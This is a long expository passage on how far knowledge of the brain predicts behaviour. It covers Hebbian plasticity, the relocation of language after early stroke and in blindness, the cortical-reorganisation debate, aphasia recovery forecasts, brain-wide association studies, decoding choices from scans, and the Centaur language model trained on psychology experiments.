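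Jonas and Kording agree that a chip differs greatly from a brain, but they argue that most of the differences make the chip easier to understand. Neurons are noisy, come in hundreds of types, work in parallel and have far more inputs than transistors, and brains are a product of evolution rather than engineering. In their view, the chip has one type of transistor and no randomness, and experimenters can reach every part of it, so methods that fail on it do not deserve much trust on a brain.

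This is a good answer for methods that only record activity, but it is less convincing for lesions, because a processor is built to run any program. The program in memory determines whether the machine plays *Donkey Kong* or *Pitfall*, and the researchers did not lesion it. A worm's touch circuit and a fly's feeding circuit are much more specialised, and biologists have learned things from lesioning them that held up in later experiments. Jonas and Kording say that their lesions would have meant more if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. How far their warning applies to another system therefore depends on whether its parts serve one task or many.

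## How language settles in the human brain and what plasticity predicts

In adults, the brain areas that handle language are specialised for it. A large stroke in these areas often leaves an adult unable to speak or understand normally, yet a baby who loses the same tissue around birth can grow up speaking well. Neuroscientists explain both this recovery and normal language development by plasticity, which they have studied at every scale from single molecules to whole brains. Plasticity is therefore a good test of how much we can predict from a learning mechanism.

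### From synapses to a language network

A neuron excites its neighbour by releasing a chemical, usually glutamate, at a synapse. The strength of this effect changes with use. According to a rule that the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed in 1949, a synapse grows stronger when the sending neuron repeatedly helps to make the receiving neuron fire. In its simplest mathematical form, the change in strength is

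Δw = η × x × y

Here x is the activity of the sending neuron, y is the activity of the receiving neuron, and η is a learning rate. Suppose η is 0.1 and activity is 1 when a neuron fires and 0 when it doesn't. If two connected neurons fire together ten times, their synapse gains 1 unit of strength. If the sender fires ten times while the receiver is silent, its strength doesn't change. When a toddler hears "ball" while looking at a ball, neurons that respond to the sound are active at the same time as those that respond to the sight, so the connections between them strengthen.

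At many synapses, the NMDA receptor detects this coincidence. It is a channel that lets calcium into the receiving neuron only if glutamate has arrived and the neuron is already electrically active. A large inflow of calcium sets off reactions that add receptors of another kind to the synapse, so the next release of glutamate has a bigger effect. A smaller, slower inflow can weaken the synapse. Hebb's rule alone would lead to runaway strengthening, because stronger synapses make neurons fire together more often, which strengthens the synapses further. Homeostatic plasticity counteracts this by weakening the inputs of neurons that fire too much and strengthening the inputs of those that fire too little.

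These rules apply across the brain, so they cannot by themselves explain why language ends up in particular places. That also depends on the long-range wiring a child starts with. In most adults, language relies on a network of areas on the outer side of the left frontal lobe and along the left temporal lobe. This network is active both when people understand language and when they produce it. Its exact position varies so much that researchers usually locate it separately in each person, by comparing brain activity during reading of sentences and of lists of made-up words.

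The left hemisphere is less dominant for language in childhood than in adulthood. Martin, Seydell-Greenwald and colleagues (2022), in *A Weak Shadow of Early Life Language Processing*, scanned 14 young adults and 39 children aged 4 to 13 while they listened to sentences. The children used the right hemisphere more than the adults did, and the adults' right hemispheres still showed a faint version of the childhood pattern.

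Researchers know much less about the stage at which most of the learning happens. Children make their biggest advance in language between the ages of one and three, when the organisation of their brains is hard to study. Tuckute, Paunov and colleagues (2022), in *Frontal language areas do not emerge in the absence of temporal language*, point out that by four or five the language network already looks largely adult. Neuroscientists therefore have a good account of how a synapse changes and a good map of the finished network, but only an outline of how synaptic changes produce that network.

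The safest prediction about language is that a child will acquire whichever one surrounds her. A baby born to Finnish parents and raised by Korean speakers will speak Korean. This prediction about capacity almost never fails for a healthy child, but its success is weak evidence for the plasticity explanation, because parents could make the same prediction long before anyone knew about synapses. Deaf children who grow up without access to a sign language invent gesture systems, known as home sign, that share key features with natural languages. Their surroundings did not supply those features, so a plasticity rule that only records which experiences occur together cannot fully explain how children acquire language.

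### Where language goes when its usual site is lost

Early brain damage provides a harder test. In the 1960s Eric Lenneberg and others suggested that language could develop in the right hemisphere after early damage to the left. Newport, Seydell-Greenwald and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Language and developmental plasticity after perinatal stroke*. They compared 15 people aged 9 to 26 who had had a stroke around birth in the brain region that normally supports language with 12 healthy siblings.

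In the scanner, each participant heard sentences such as "A big gray animal is an elephant" and pressed a button if the sentence was true. As a control, they heard the same sentences played backwards and listened for a beep. Subtracting the activity in the control task from the activity in the sentence task shows which areas respond to language rather than just sound. All the siblings relied mainly on the left hemisphere for sentences, while 14 of the 15 stroke participants relied mainly on the right, using the areas that mirror the usual ones on the left. The exception, who still relied on the left, had one of the two smallest areas of damage.

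The stroke participants' language was close to normal. They did as well as their siblings on tests of word structure, passive sentences and complex grammar. They scored slightly lower on one very easy test, 98% against 99.7%. They also processed tone of voice normally, although that task usually uses the same right-hemisphere areas their language had moved to. The two functions occupied somewhat separate patches of that region.

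This is enough to predict that after a large stroke of this kind around birth, language will most likely develop in the right hemisphere. The rate of 14 out of 15 is imprecise, because with so few people a standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 68% to nearly 100%. Newport and colleagues also chose participants who had been born at full term and had few other medical problems, so the prediction may not hold for other children. *The long-term negative impact of childhood stroke on language* reports that children who had a stroke around birth often score below healthy children on language tests well into middle childhood, and that epilepsy accounts for much of the difference.

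Within the group, the size and location of the damage made almost no difference to the result. Even participants who still had healthy tissue in some of the usual language areas mostly developed the whole network in the other hemisphere. Someone who expected only the damaged parts of the network to move would have been wrong.

Tuckute and colleagues studied one person in much more detail. EG, a woman with a graduate degree, was born without her left temporal lobe, probably because of an early stroke, and found out only when she had a scan at 25 for an unrelated reason. From earlier cases, the researchers expected to find a language network in her right hemisphere, but they did not know whether her intact left frontal lobe would also have language areas. It should have them if frontal language areas develop independently, but not if they need input from the temporal areas on the same side.

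The prediction about her right hemisphere was correct. Her left frontal lobe did not respond to language in either of two sessions three years apart, though it did respond to difficult sums, so the tissue was working. The mechanism-level hypothesis that temporal areas are needed to set up the frontal ones had predicted this lack of response to language, and a competing hypothesis had predicted the opposite. The result favours the first hypothesis, but it comes from a single person.

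EG's doctors had made worse predictions. In a note published with the paper, she recalls several professionals telling her that she should have seizures and a vocabulary no better than a ten-year-old's. She has no seizures, her vocabulary is in the 98th percentile, and she learned Russian well enough to dream in it. The doctors were apparently reasoning from what such damage does to an adult brain that has already developed, but EG's brain had developed around the gap.

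*The cerebellum specializes for language* reports that later scans of EG found a language area in the right half of her cerebellum, at the back of the brain, and that a person born without any left hemisphere has one there too. This too was unexpected, because each half of the cerebellum is connected mainly to the opposite side of the cortex, and most researchers thought that its language areas depend on input from that side. Knowing how regions are connected was not enough to predict which would specialise.

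Sign languages help to explain what these areas do. *What the Hands Reveal about the Brain* (1987), by Howard Poizner, Edward Klima and Ursula Bellugi, describes six deaf signers with damage to one side of the brain. The three with left-sided damage had aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage, in their signing. The three with right-sided damage signed fluently but had trouble with spatial tasks such as drawing. Signing depended on the left hemisphere in these patients, even though signers take in language by eye and use the space around them for grammar, and the right hemisphere handles much of spatial perception. A neurologist can therefore extend a prediction about speech to sign language. Newport and colleagues conclude that hearing and control of the voice cannot be the only reasons language settles where it does.

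### Language in the visual cortex

Researchers have found language processing in the visual cortex of people born blind. Earlier scans had shown activity there during verbal tasks, but the cause might have been effort or memory. In *Language processing in the occipital cortex of congenitally blind adults*, Bedny, Pascual-Leone and colleagues (2011) designed two experiments in which the tasks with the least language were the hardest. In the first, participants listened either to stories or to speech played backwards. They answered 82% of questions correctly for the stories and 54% for the backward speech. If the visual cortex responded to effort, it should have been more active for the backward speech.

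In blind participants, the left visual cortex was more active for the stories. The second experiment added lists of real words, lists of nonsense words, and grammatical sentences with nonsense words in place of nouns and verbs. Several areas of the blind participants' visual cortex responded to both grammar and word meaning, much as the usual language areas do in sighted people. These areas were also more closely synchronised with frontal language areas than the same areas are in sighted people.

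A scan cannot show whether this activity contributes to language. In 2004 researchers tested this with magnetic pulses that briefly disrupt a patch of cortex. Nine people who had lost their sight by early childhood and nine sighted people heard a noun, such as "apple", and had to reply with a fitting verb, such as "eat". Pulses to the primary visual cortex raised the blind group's average error rate from about 10% to 16%, while the sighted group's stayed near 10%. Most of the added errors were errors of meaning, such as answering "jump" to "apple". Like a lesion, the pulses provide evidence from intervention, but that evidence is weaker than it seems because a pulse may also disturb regions connected to the target. *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision* still treats the contribution of early visual areas to word meaning as an open question.

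The age at which people go blind affects how their visual cortex responds to language. In *A sensitive period for language in the visual cortex*, Bedny, Pascual-Leone and colleagues compared people born blind with people who went blind at age nine or later. The left visual cortex responded more to sentences than to backward speech only in those born blind.

*Visual cortex recruitment during language processing in blind individuals* (2019) connects these findings to Hebb's rule through a simulation of frontal, temporal and visual areas that learned words by strengthening connections between neurons that fired together. When the simulation received no visual input, the circuits for words spread into the visual areas, because no competing activity kept them out. The simulation shows that a rule governing synapses can change what whole regions do. But the modellers already knew the result they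 were trying to reproduce, so the simulation provides an explanation but not yet a prediction.

### The dispute over reorganisation

Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, argue that the brain never rewires itself, even in such cases. They accept that synapses change and that patients recover, but they deny that an area can take on a kind of processing for which it had no capacity before. In their view, plasticity strengthens or unmasks capacities that were already there. *Our brains are not able to rewire themselves* (2023), a summary from Makin's institute, the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit, describes these capacities as latent and present since birth.

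They set three conditions for real reorganisation. The area must receive a new input (or, in motor cortex, produce a new output), it must perform a computation that it does not normally perform, and both changes must matter for behaviour. One of their examples is the mouse brain, which has a separate cluster of cells for each whisker. When researchers destroyed one cluster, neighbouring cells seemed to take over its whisker. Closer recording showed that no more cells responded to that whisker than before. Some neighbouring cells had always responded to it, and their responses became stronger only after the experimenters plucked the other whiskers, which forced the mouse to rely on that one.

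Their hardest case is a series of experiments on newborn ferrets. Surgeons diverted nerve fibres from the eye into a pathway that leads to the auditory cortex. In adulthood the auditory cortex had patches of cells tuned to the orientation of lines, as visual cortex does, and the ferrets used it to detect light. They largely lost this ability when the experimenters destroyed the auditory cortex. Makin and Krakauer reply that detection is a generic task that the auditory cortex could already do with sounds. The ferrets did not have to use the new tuning to orientation, so Makin and Krakauer think the experiments do not meet the third condition.

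The argument works best for the stroke cases. *Against cortical reorganisation* includes the scans of EG and notes that healthy people already activate the same right-hemisphere areas when they process language, though less strongly than the left. Her brain did not need to assign language to tissue uninvolved in it. Newport and colleagues agree that plasticity is constrained, since language kept appearing in the same two sets of regions. They also attribute successful recovery to young children's use of both hemispheres for language.

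Blindness is a harder case for Makin and Krakauer. They quote a claim from *Evidence from Blindness for a Cognitively Pluripotent Cortex* (Bedny, 2017) as an example of the view they oppose. Pluripotent here means able to take on a wide range of unrelated functions. Bedny's evidence is that the visual cortex of blind people responds to the grammar of sentences and the difficulty of equations, neither of which resembles anything vision requires. *Developing cortex is functionally pluripotent* (Saccone, Tian and Bedny, 2024), published after Makin and Krakauer's article, defends the same position.

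*Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness* describes an intermediate account, in which each area keeps its usual job but applies it to a different sense. This fits some of the findings in blind people well. For example, an area that normally tracks moving objects responds to moving sounds in blind people. Processing grammar is much harder to describe as a visual job applied to a new input. Makin and Krakauer suggest that much of the cortex has a general capacity that can work on many kinds of input. That may be right, but the more general the capacity, the less it differs in practice from pluripotency.

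If language can only move to areas that already have some part in it, those areas should respond at least weakly to language in people who have suffered no loss. The right hemisphere does, but the visual cortex mostly does not. In sighted adults, its activity stays at or below resting level when they hear words. This does not settle the dispute, because years of sight may have suppressed a capacity present at birth, and nobody has a comparable measurement from newborns.

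The dispute matters for prediction. If the cortex were freely rewritable, plasticity would explain recovery in general but would not help predict where a lost function will go. If Makin and Krakauer are right, predictions depend mostly on the anatomy that existed before the injury, and plasticity only explains how part of it grew stronger. The best forecasts in this area do combine knowledge of existing structure with knowledge of how synapses change.

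### How learning falls off with age

People often say that children learn languages easily because their brains are more plastic. A sensitive period is a period of development when experience has an unusually large effect. Testing for one in first languages is difficult because nearly every hearing child is exposed to a language from birth. *First language acquisition differs from second language acquisition in prelingually deaf signers* explains that much of the evidence therefore comes from deaf people whose families did not sign and who were exposed to their first accessible language late.

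*Restricted language access during childhood affects adult brain structure* (2023) reports on such a group. The later its members had first encountered American Sign Language, the worse they were at judging whether signed sentences were grammatical. The correlation was −0.65, so age of first exposure accounted for about 42% of the variation in scores (0.65 squared), and other factors accounted for the rest. This supports a clear statistical prediction. It also matters in practice, because it suggests that delaying a deaf child's access to sign language does lasting harm.

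Second-language learning provides far more data, but researchers don't agree on the age at which it becomes harder. *The Critical Period Hypothesis in Second Language Acquisition* (2013) lists proposed cut-offs at 12, 15, 16 and 18, with earlier ones for pronunciation. In 2018 Joshua Hartshorne, Joshua Tenenbaum and Steven Pinker tried to settle the question with an online grammar quiz taken by about two-thirds of a million English speakers. A learner's score depends on current age, starting age and years of practice, and any two of these determine the third. The large sample let the researchers fit a model of how fast people learn at each age. They estimated that the ability to learn grammar stays roughly constant until about 17.4 years and then declines.

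That figure is more precise than the data support. Frans van der Slik and colleagues reanalysed the data in 2021, treating different kinds of learners separately. For people who had started later or learned outside an English-speaking country, a steady decline fitted better than a sudden drop in the late teens. Many people also leave school and start work at that age, so even a real drop at 17 might not be caused by changes in the brain.

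How many adults can still reach a native level depends partly on which native speakers they are compared with. *Is Adult Second Language Acquisition Defective?* (2020) compares two groups of native English speakers on the same grammar test. The normal range was 83 to 100 in a group with varied schooling and 89 to 100 in a group with about two more years of education on average. A late learner who scores 85 would fall within the native range only when compared with the first group.

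Children clearly recover language better than adults after brain damage, but it is unclear at what age this advantage ends. Newport and colleagues propose that children can recover by using the right hemisphere for as long as language remains spread over both sides of the brain, which may be only the first few years of life. This would explain why a stroke at birth and a stroke at 60 have such different results, but it doesn't give a specific age after which to expect the adult outcome.

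### Forecasting recovery after an adult stroke

About 30% of adults who have a stroke develop aphasia, and fewer than 24% of those recover fully within 18 months. Doctors would like to know early which patients will. *Patient's assessment and prediction of recovery after stroke* (2023) describes a simple rule based on a language test given 72 hours after the stroke. A patient will, on average, regain 73% of the points that she has lost by the three-month mark:

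expected gain = 0.73 × (maximum score − score at 72 hours)

Someone who has lost 20 points should regain about 15. The rule needs no scan and no theory of recovery.

Thomas Hope, Cathy Price and colleagues warned in 2019 that rules of this type can seem more accurate than they are. For example, three patients might lose 10, 20 and 30 points and still be 4, 2 and 4 points short after three months. Their gains of 6, 18 and 26 points correlate almost perfectly with their initial losses (0.99). But the initial losses have zero correlation with the final shortfalls, so they don't help predict who will end up worse off. Patients who lose more have more to regain, and this alone can create most of a rule's apparent accuracy.

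Price and Hope's project, PLORAS, keeps a large database of brain scans and language scores from stroke patients. It forecasts a new patient's recovery by looking at how people with similar damage were doing at various times after their strokes, so the prediction depends on where the lesion is and how long ago it happened. Size matters too, since large lesions in the left hemisphere generally go with poorer recovery, but *Neuroplasticity of Language Networks in Aphasia* (2019) reports that location may matter as much or more. Damage towards the back of the upper temporal lobe suggests a poorer recovery.

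*Multivariate lesion symptom mapping for predicting trajectories of recovery from aphasia* (2024) reports models that explained about 60% of the variance in aphasia severity after one year. The location of the damage was crucial to many of the predictions. This is impressive for a complex illness, but predictions for individual patients can still be far off. A model that explains 60% of the variance has a typical error about 63% (√0.4) as large as the error from predicting the average for everybody.

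Recovery can also continue for years, so a forecast for one date may not fit another. To measure this, *Testing the disconnectome symptom discoverer model on out-of-sample post-stroke language outcomes* (2023) applied a model trained on one-year outcomes to 314 PLORAS patients about a year after their stroke and to 340 who were more than five years past theirs. Two people with the same lesion can also recover very differently, and the 2024 models did not include information about the patient's brain before the stroke, its general health, or how much speech therapy the patient receives.

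These forecasts depend only partly on mechanism. Researchers know which damage to measure because they know that language relies on particular areas, but the rest of the forecast comes from statistics about earlier patients. Nobody calculates a patient's recovery from Hebb's rule, because nobody can measure the strengths of the surviving synapses or know in advance what the patient will experience.

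### Sentences and beliefs

A good forecast of recovery can rule out some of what a patient might say. A neurologist may be confident that a patient with severe damage will not give a fluent speech next week. She may also predict that the patient will name about half of the objects on a picture test, though not which half. As language returns, the patient can say a wider range of sentences, and the lesion becomes less useful for predicting which ones the patient will say.

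Even this much is unavailable for a healthy speaker. Her next sentence depends on what somebody has just asked, what she remembers and what she wants, all of which her current brain activity reflects. Hebb's rule takes that activity as input, the x and y in the equation, and cannot predict it. The language network's location doesn't predict what she will say either, since most adults have the network in roughly the same place and say different things. EG made this point in a note about her own scans, writing that she found them interesting but that they do "not tell others who I am".

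Beliefs are even harder to predict. A neuroscientist can predict that a child in a Korean-speaking home will learn Korean, and that the child will be able to say either that a particular bridge is safe or that it is dangerous. Which of these the child comes to believe will depend on the bridge and on whom the child trusts.

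## Predicting what a person will do, with and without brain data

Researchers have compared brain scans of tens of thousands of people with what those people can do and how they feel. These comparisons only partly test the premise that knowledge of the brain does not predict behaviour, because a scan leaves out much of the mechanism. It averages the activity of many thousands of neurons and cannot show how strong any synapse is. But nobody has more detailed data on the living brains of large numbers of healthy people.

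### Brain scans and differences between people

A brain-wide association study looks for features of the brain that vary with a trait across people. The trait might be a score on a reasoning test or the number of psychological problems a parent reports. The feature might be the thickness of the cortex at some point, or functional connectivity, which is how closely the activity of two regions rises and falls together. The median imaging study has about 25 participants. *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals* (Marek, Tervo-Clemmens et al., 2022) tests whether that is enough by analysing three of the largest collections of scans, covering about 50,000 people.

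In a group of 3,928 children aged nine and ten, the median correlation between a brain feature and a trait was 0.01, ignoring sign. Only 1% of the correlations were above about 0.06, and the largest that held up in a second group of children was 0.16. A correlation of 0.16 accounts for less than 3% of the variation in a trait. Using that brain feature to predict each child's score would produce errors about 99% as large as those from predicting the average for every child.

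Smaller studies had often reported correlations above 0.2. With 25 people, chance alone can raise or lower a correlation by as much as 0.5. A study of that size needs a correlation of about 0.4 to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance, so it can only detect a true correlation of 0.1 by overestimating it fourfold. Journals prefer significant results, so they tend to publish the overestimates. Marek and colleagues found that in samples of fewer than 500 people, only about 5% of associations replicated. They calculated that a study would need about 9,500 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the strongest 1% of associations, after a strict correction for the number of tests.

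Programs that combine many brain features do better. The best result was a correlation of 0.39 between predicted and actual scores on tests of vocabulary and reading. That accounts for about 15% of the variation in scores, and a forecaster using these predictions would make errors about 8% smaller than one who predicted the average score for everyone.

In *Choosing Prediction Over Explanation in Psychology* (2017), Tal Yarkoni and Jacob Westfall pointed out that psychologists usually reported how well a model fitted the data they had built it from. A flexible model can overfit, which means it fits the noise in those data along with the real pattern. Yarkoni and Westfall recommended testing each model on people whose data were not used to build it.

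Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023) used this remedy in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, a reply to Marek's team. They repeatedly trained a model on some of their participants and tested it on the rest, which eliminated the average overestimate. With a different algorithm and high-quality scans, 75 to 500 people were enough to get replicable results for five of the six characteristics they examined, one of which was age. However, a replicable link may still be too weak to be useful. They calculated that a model that explains only 1% of the variation has an 80% chance of replicating in a sample of 801 people.

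Longer scans also improve prediction. *Longer scans boost prediction and cut costs in brain-wide association studies* (Ooi, Orban and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model trained on 14-minute scans of 200 people predicted a general measure of cognitive ability with a correlation of 0.33. Lengthening the scans to 58 minutes raised the correlation to 0.40, while scanning 700 people for 14 minutes each instead raised it to 0.45. A correlation of 0.45 still leaves about 80% of the variation unexplained.

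Researchers can also choose their participants better. *Study design features increase replicability in brain-wide association studies* (Kang, Seidlitz and colleagues, 2024) found that a study recruiting mostly from the two ends of the age range could detect the link between age and grey matter volume with fewer than 100 people, instead of about 200. This design makes an existing link easier to detect but no stronger, so it is more useful for discovering links than for predicting an ordinary person's score.

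The effects are much larger when researchers compare a person with herself. Spisak and colleagues cite a model of physical pain trained on only 20 people. In more than 600 people from other studies, its readings differed between states of the same person by 2.3 standard deviations on average, a very large effect. Marek and colleagues note that studies using lesions, treatments or repeated measurements of the same person have found many links between brain and behaviour in small samples. This fits the evidence from stroke patients and worms, where predictions about the effects of interventions did well. A weak correlation between connectivity and test scores does not refute any mechanism, because nobody derived the correlation from an account of how the brain answers the test questions.

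### Reading a choice from the brain in advance

A test score averages over many answers, but Soon, Brass and colleagues (2008), in *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain*, tried to predict a single choice, which of two buttons a person would press next. Participants lay in a scanner and watched letters that changed every half-second. They pressed a button with their left or right index finger whenever they felt the urge, then reported which letter was on the screen when they decided. They waited 22 seconds on average before pressing, and most said they had decided in the last second before pressing.

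A program learned to distinguish left presses from right ones from patterns of activity in small patches of the brain. In two regions, one at the very front of the brain and one further back in the parietal lobe, it could do this up to seven seconds before people were aware of having decided. The scanner measures changes in blood oxygen, which lag behind the activity of neurons, so the neural activity may have come up to ten seconds before they were aware.

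The long lead time attracted attention, but the accuracy was modest. *Timing and awareness of movement decisions* (Guggisberg and Mottaz, 2013) puts the accuracy of such predictions at 55–60%, compared with 50% for guessing. A repeat of the experiment with a more powerful scanner reached at most 57% (Bode, He and colleagues, 2011, *Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using Ultra-High Field fMRI*).

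A much cheaper method predicts choices as well as brain scans do, using only the person's previous choice. People who try to choose at random switch between two options too often, about 60% of the time. Suppose someone presses right, left, left, left, right, left, right, left, right, right. She has pressed each button five times, but a forecaster who always expects a switch will be correct for six of the nine presses after the first. Lages, Boyle and Jaworska (2013), in *Flipping a coin in your head without monitoring outcomes*, use a sequence like this to explain their objection to the brain-scan results. When two of them repeated the choice tasks without a scanner, a program given only a person's previous choice correctly predicted the next one 61.6% of the time in one task and 64.1% in the other. They suspected that the scanner had picked up traces of the previous choice.

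Soon, Allefeld and colleagues (2014), in *Predictive brain signals best predict upcoming and not previous choices*, accepted that the previous choice predicts the next with about 62–64% accuracy in their own data. But if the early signal were only a trace of the previous choice, it should reveal that choice better than the coming one, and they found no information about the previous choice in it. This is a good answer to the objection that the signal was left over from the previous choice. Still, a record of someone's previous choice is at least as useful for prediction as a scanner that, by Marek's estimate, costs about $1,000 an hour.

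It is also unclear whether the early activity is a decision. In the 1980s the physiologist Benjamin Libet found that an electrical signal over the brain's motor areas begins to build up a few hundred milliseconds before people report deciding to move. Some researchers now think that this signal comes from random fluctuations that accumulate until they cross a threshold, and that the decision happens only then. *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements* (2023) describes the evidence for random fluctuations as only indirect. A similar account might apply to the button experiment, because a slight early leaning towards the left button would let a program predict the choice better than chance before the person had decided.

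The task also lacked most of what makes choices predictable in ordinary life, because nothing depended on which button people pressed. If the experimenters had paid ten euros for every left press, anyone could have predicted nearly all the presses without brain data.

### Reasons, habits and roles

A forecast based on the ten euros relies on what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance. The forecaster treats someone as a rational agent, works out what she probably believes and wants in her situation, and predicts that she will act on those beliefs to get what she wants. Dennett applied the same method to chess computers. He contrasted it with the physical stance, which predicts from physical states and laws, and the design stance, which assumes that a thing will work as designed, as most people assume of an alarm clock.

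In his essay "True Believers" (1981), Dennett imagines a contest between an ordinary person and a Martian who can calculate the path of every particle. Both hear Mrs Gardner answer a telephone call from her husband. She says that he is coming home within the hour with his boss, and she asks him to pick up some wine. The person predicts that a car will soon pull up with two people in it, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian can make the same prediction only after an immense calculation, and cannot see how the person did it.

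The human can ignore the neurons partly because the telephone call contains most of the information needed, and partly because people adapt to obstacles. If the usual road is closed, Mr Gardner will take another, and if the first shop has no wine, he will try a second. His muscle movements and brain activity will differ, but he will still arrive with the wine. Someone predicting only his arrival doesn't need to know his route, just as a biologist can predict a crab's normal stomach rhythm without knowing how that crab's circuit is tuned.

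Forecasts of this kind are usually coarse. Dennett concedes that they will not give the exact words of a politician's speech, though they may make it almost certain that she won't support the unions tonight. They also assume that the person's brain is working normally. If Mr Gardner has a stroke on the way home, his desire for wine will no longer predict much, but a neurologist who knows where the damage is can predict some of the things he will be unable to do.

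Habits make people predictable even to a forecaster who knows nothing about their reasons. *Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility* (Song et al., 2010) studied three months of phone records from 50,000 people. At any given hour of the week, a typical person was at their most usual place for that hour about 70% of the time. The paper estimated from the regularity of people's movements that an ideal algorithm could predict a person's location up to 93% of the time.

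Roles and settings also help predict behaviour. A passenger who has never met the bus driver can predict her next 20 turns from the route map. Roger Barker spent years recording the daily lives of children in a small Kansas town. In *Ecological Psychology* (1968), he reported that some features of behaviour varied less between children in the same setting than between the settings one child moved through in a day.

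Knowledge about a person is much less helpful for predicting events that happen once and have many causes. In a 2020 study led by the sociologist Matthew Salganik, 160 teams tried to predict how 15-year-olds and their families were faring, using thousands of measurements collected since the children were born. The best models explained only about a fifth of the variation in school grades and were hardly better than a simple model with four variables. People are sometimes hard to predict from any kind of data, so when predictions from brain data fail, neuroscience is not always at fault.

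### A language model trained on human choices

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues tried to build one model that could predict choices in almost any psychology experiment. They wrote out 160 experiments as plain text, including more than 10 million choices made by over 60,000 people. They then added a small set of weights to Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, and trained those weights to predict the choices. The resulting model, Centaur, takes as input the instructions and everything a participant has done so far, and gives a probability for each possible next choice.

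The researchers scored each prediction by its loss, in this case

loss = −ln(probability given to the choice the person made)

On participants whose data were not used in training, Centaur's average loss was 0.44, compared with 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for the individual tasks and 0.58 for Llama without the extra training. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 64%, 57% and 56%, respectively, for the choice the person made. Centaur was clearly ahead, but even a general language model nearly matched the psychologists' models.

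Centaur also predicted choices better than the original Llama in experiments that differed from its training data. One experiment changed the story around a task from the training data, replacing spaceships with magic carpets. Another gave people three options instead of the two in the training version, and a third used logical reasoning problems, a kind of task missing from the training data.

Critics have questioned whether Centaur is a model of the mind. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues, in *Centaur: A Model Without a Theory* (2025), found that it could repeat 256 digits in a memory test, while most people manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding removed the task instructions or replaced them with misleading ones. Centaur's predictions were less accurate but still surprisingly good, which suggests that it relies heavily on patterns in people's earlier answers. Sabrina Namazova and colleagues,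 in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025), had Centaur take part in experiments by itself, building on its own earlier choices instead of a real person's. Its behaviour then differed systematically from people's.

None of this contradicts the original scores. Centaur predicts a person's next choice well from her previous ones, but this doesn't mean that it reaches its predictions the way she reaches her choices. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* describes a similar gap in physics. Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network on tens of millions of simulated planetary orbits, and it predicted the planets' future positions very accurately. When they trained it further to predict the forces between the bodies, its answers implied a different law of gravity for each subset of the data. Newton's law also applies to falling apples and rockets, but nobody could have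 used the network's collection of rules to work out a rocket's path.

### Whether accuracy costs understanding

Yarkoni and Westfall would probably have regarded Centaur as progress. They complained that psychology was full of intricate theories of mental mechanisms with little or unknown ability to predict behaviour, and they thought that concentrating on prediction for a while would lead to better explanations. Few people now defend Hempel's claim that explanation and prediction differ only in timing, so Yarkoni and Westfall's view is a forecast about how research will go, and it may be wrong.

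Chirimuuta, who sees a trade-off between accuracy and understanding, has a reason to doubt it. In *Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience* (2018), she discusses programs that turn recordings from the motor cortex into movements of a robotic arm. For nearly three decades, many of them used a simple method from 1986. It assumes that each neuron has a preferred direction and fires less as the intended movement turns away from it:

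firing rate = baseline + k × cos(angle between intended and preferred direction)

Here k is how strongly the neuron responds to direction. The program draws an arrow in each neuron's preferred direction, makes it longer the more the neuron fires, and adds up the arrows. If the neurons that prefer "right" fire a lot and those that prefer "up" fire a little, the arm moves right and slightly upwards. Neuroscientists now think that both of the method's assumptions are wrong, the cosine rule and the even spread of preferred directions. The arm still works reasonably well, partly because the user's brain learns to compensate. Newer programs based on neural networks are more accurate but much harder to understand.

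Chirimuuta borrows a test from the philosopher Henk de Regt, by which a theory is intelligible if scientists can see broadly what it implies without doing the exact calculation. The arrow method passes this test, but Centaur fails because nobody can say what it will predict for a new experiment without running it. According to Crook and Kästner, Chirimuuta holds that writing out a trained network's equations would not help much, because there would still be far too many terms.

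Crook and Kästner reply that scientists want to understand the brain, and that a model can help even if it is hard to understand itself. For example, Binz and colleagues studied an experiment in which people chose between two products using ratings from several experts, some more reliable than others. DeepSeek-R1, another language model, suggested that people pick the product with more positive ratings and consult the most reliable expert only to break a tie. Centaur did not explain people's choices, but comparing its predictions with this rule's showed the researchers how much the rule missed. The choices that only Centaur had predicted led them to a better rule, a mixture of the two strategies, which fitted the data about as well as Centaur and which anyone can read.

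In some tasks a network can be both accurate and readable from the start. Li Ji-An, Marcus Benna and Marcelo Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, studied six tasks in which people or animals learn from rewards. In a typical task, someone chooses repeatedly between two options that pay out with different probabilities. A standard model from psychology keeps an estimate V of what an option is worth and updates it after each reward r:

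V(new) = V(old) + α × (r − V(old))

With a learning rate α of 0.2 and a reward of 1, an estimate V of 0.5 rises to 0.6, while an estimate of 0.9 rises only to 0.92. Plotting the change in V against its old value gives a straight line.

Ji-An and colleagues trained networks with one to four units to predict the choices of individual people and animals, without assuming a learning rule in advance. These networks often predicted better than the classical models and about as well as much larger networks. A network with a single unit carries one number from each choice to the next. In a task with two options that each give a reward or don't, every turn has four possible outcomes, so four curves fully describe how the network updates that number. The network matches the standard model where a curve is straight, while a bend means that the learning rate depends on how strong the preference already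 is. The researchers found departures of this kind that the classical models had missed.

This is an exception to Chirimuuta's trade-off, at least for simple tasks. The curves describe behaviour at Marr's algorithmic level, and a researcher can use them to work out by hand how a particular animal's preference should shift after an unusual run of wins. They don't identify the neurons that implement the algorithm, and another algorithm could in principle produce the same choices. They also apply only to the task the animal was doing. A network with four units cannot process the instructions for a new experiment, so it cannot go from predicting a person's choices on a slot machine to predicting their answers to a logic puzzle, as Centaur can to some extent.

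## A small network whose learned algorithm is known

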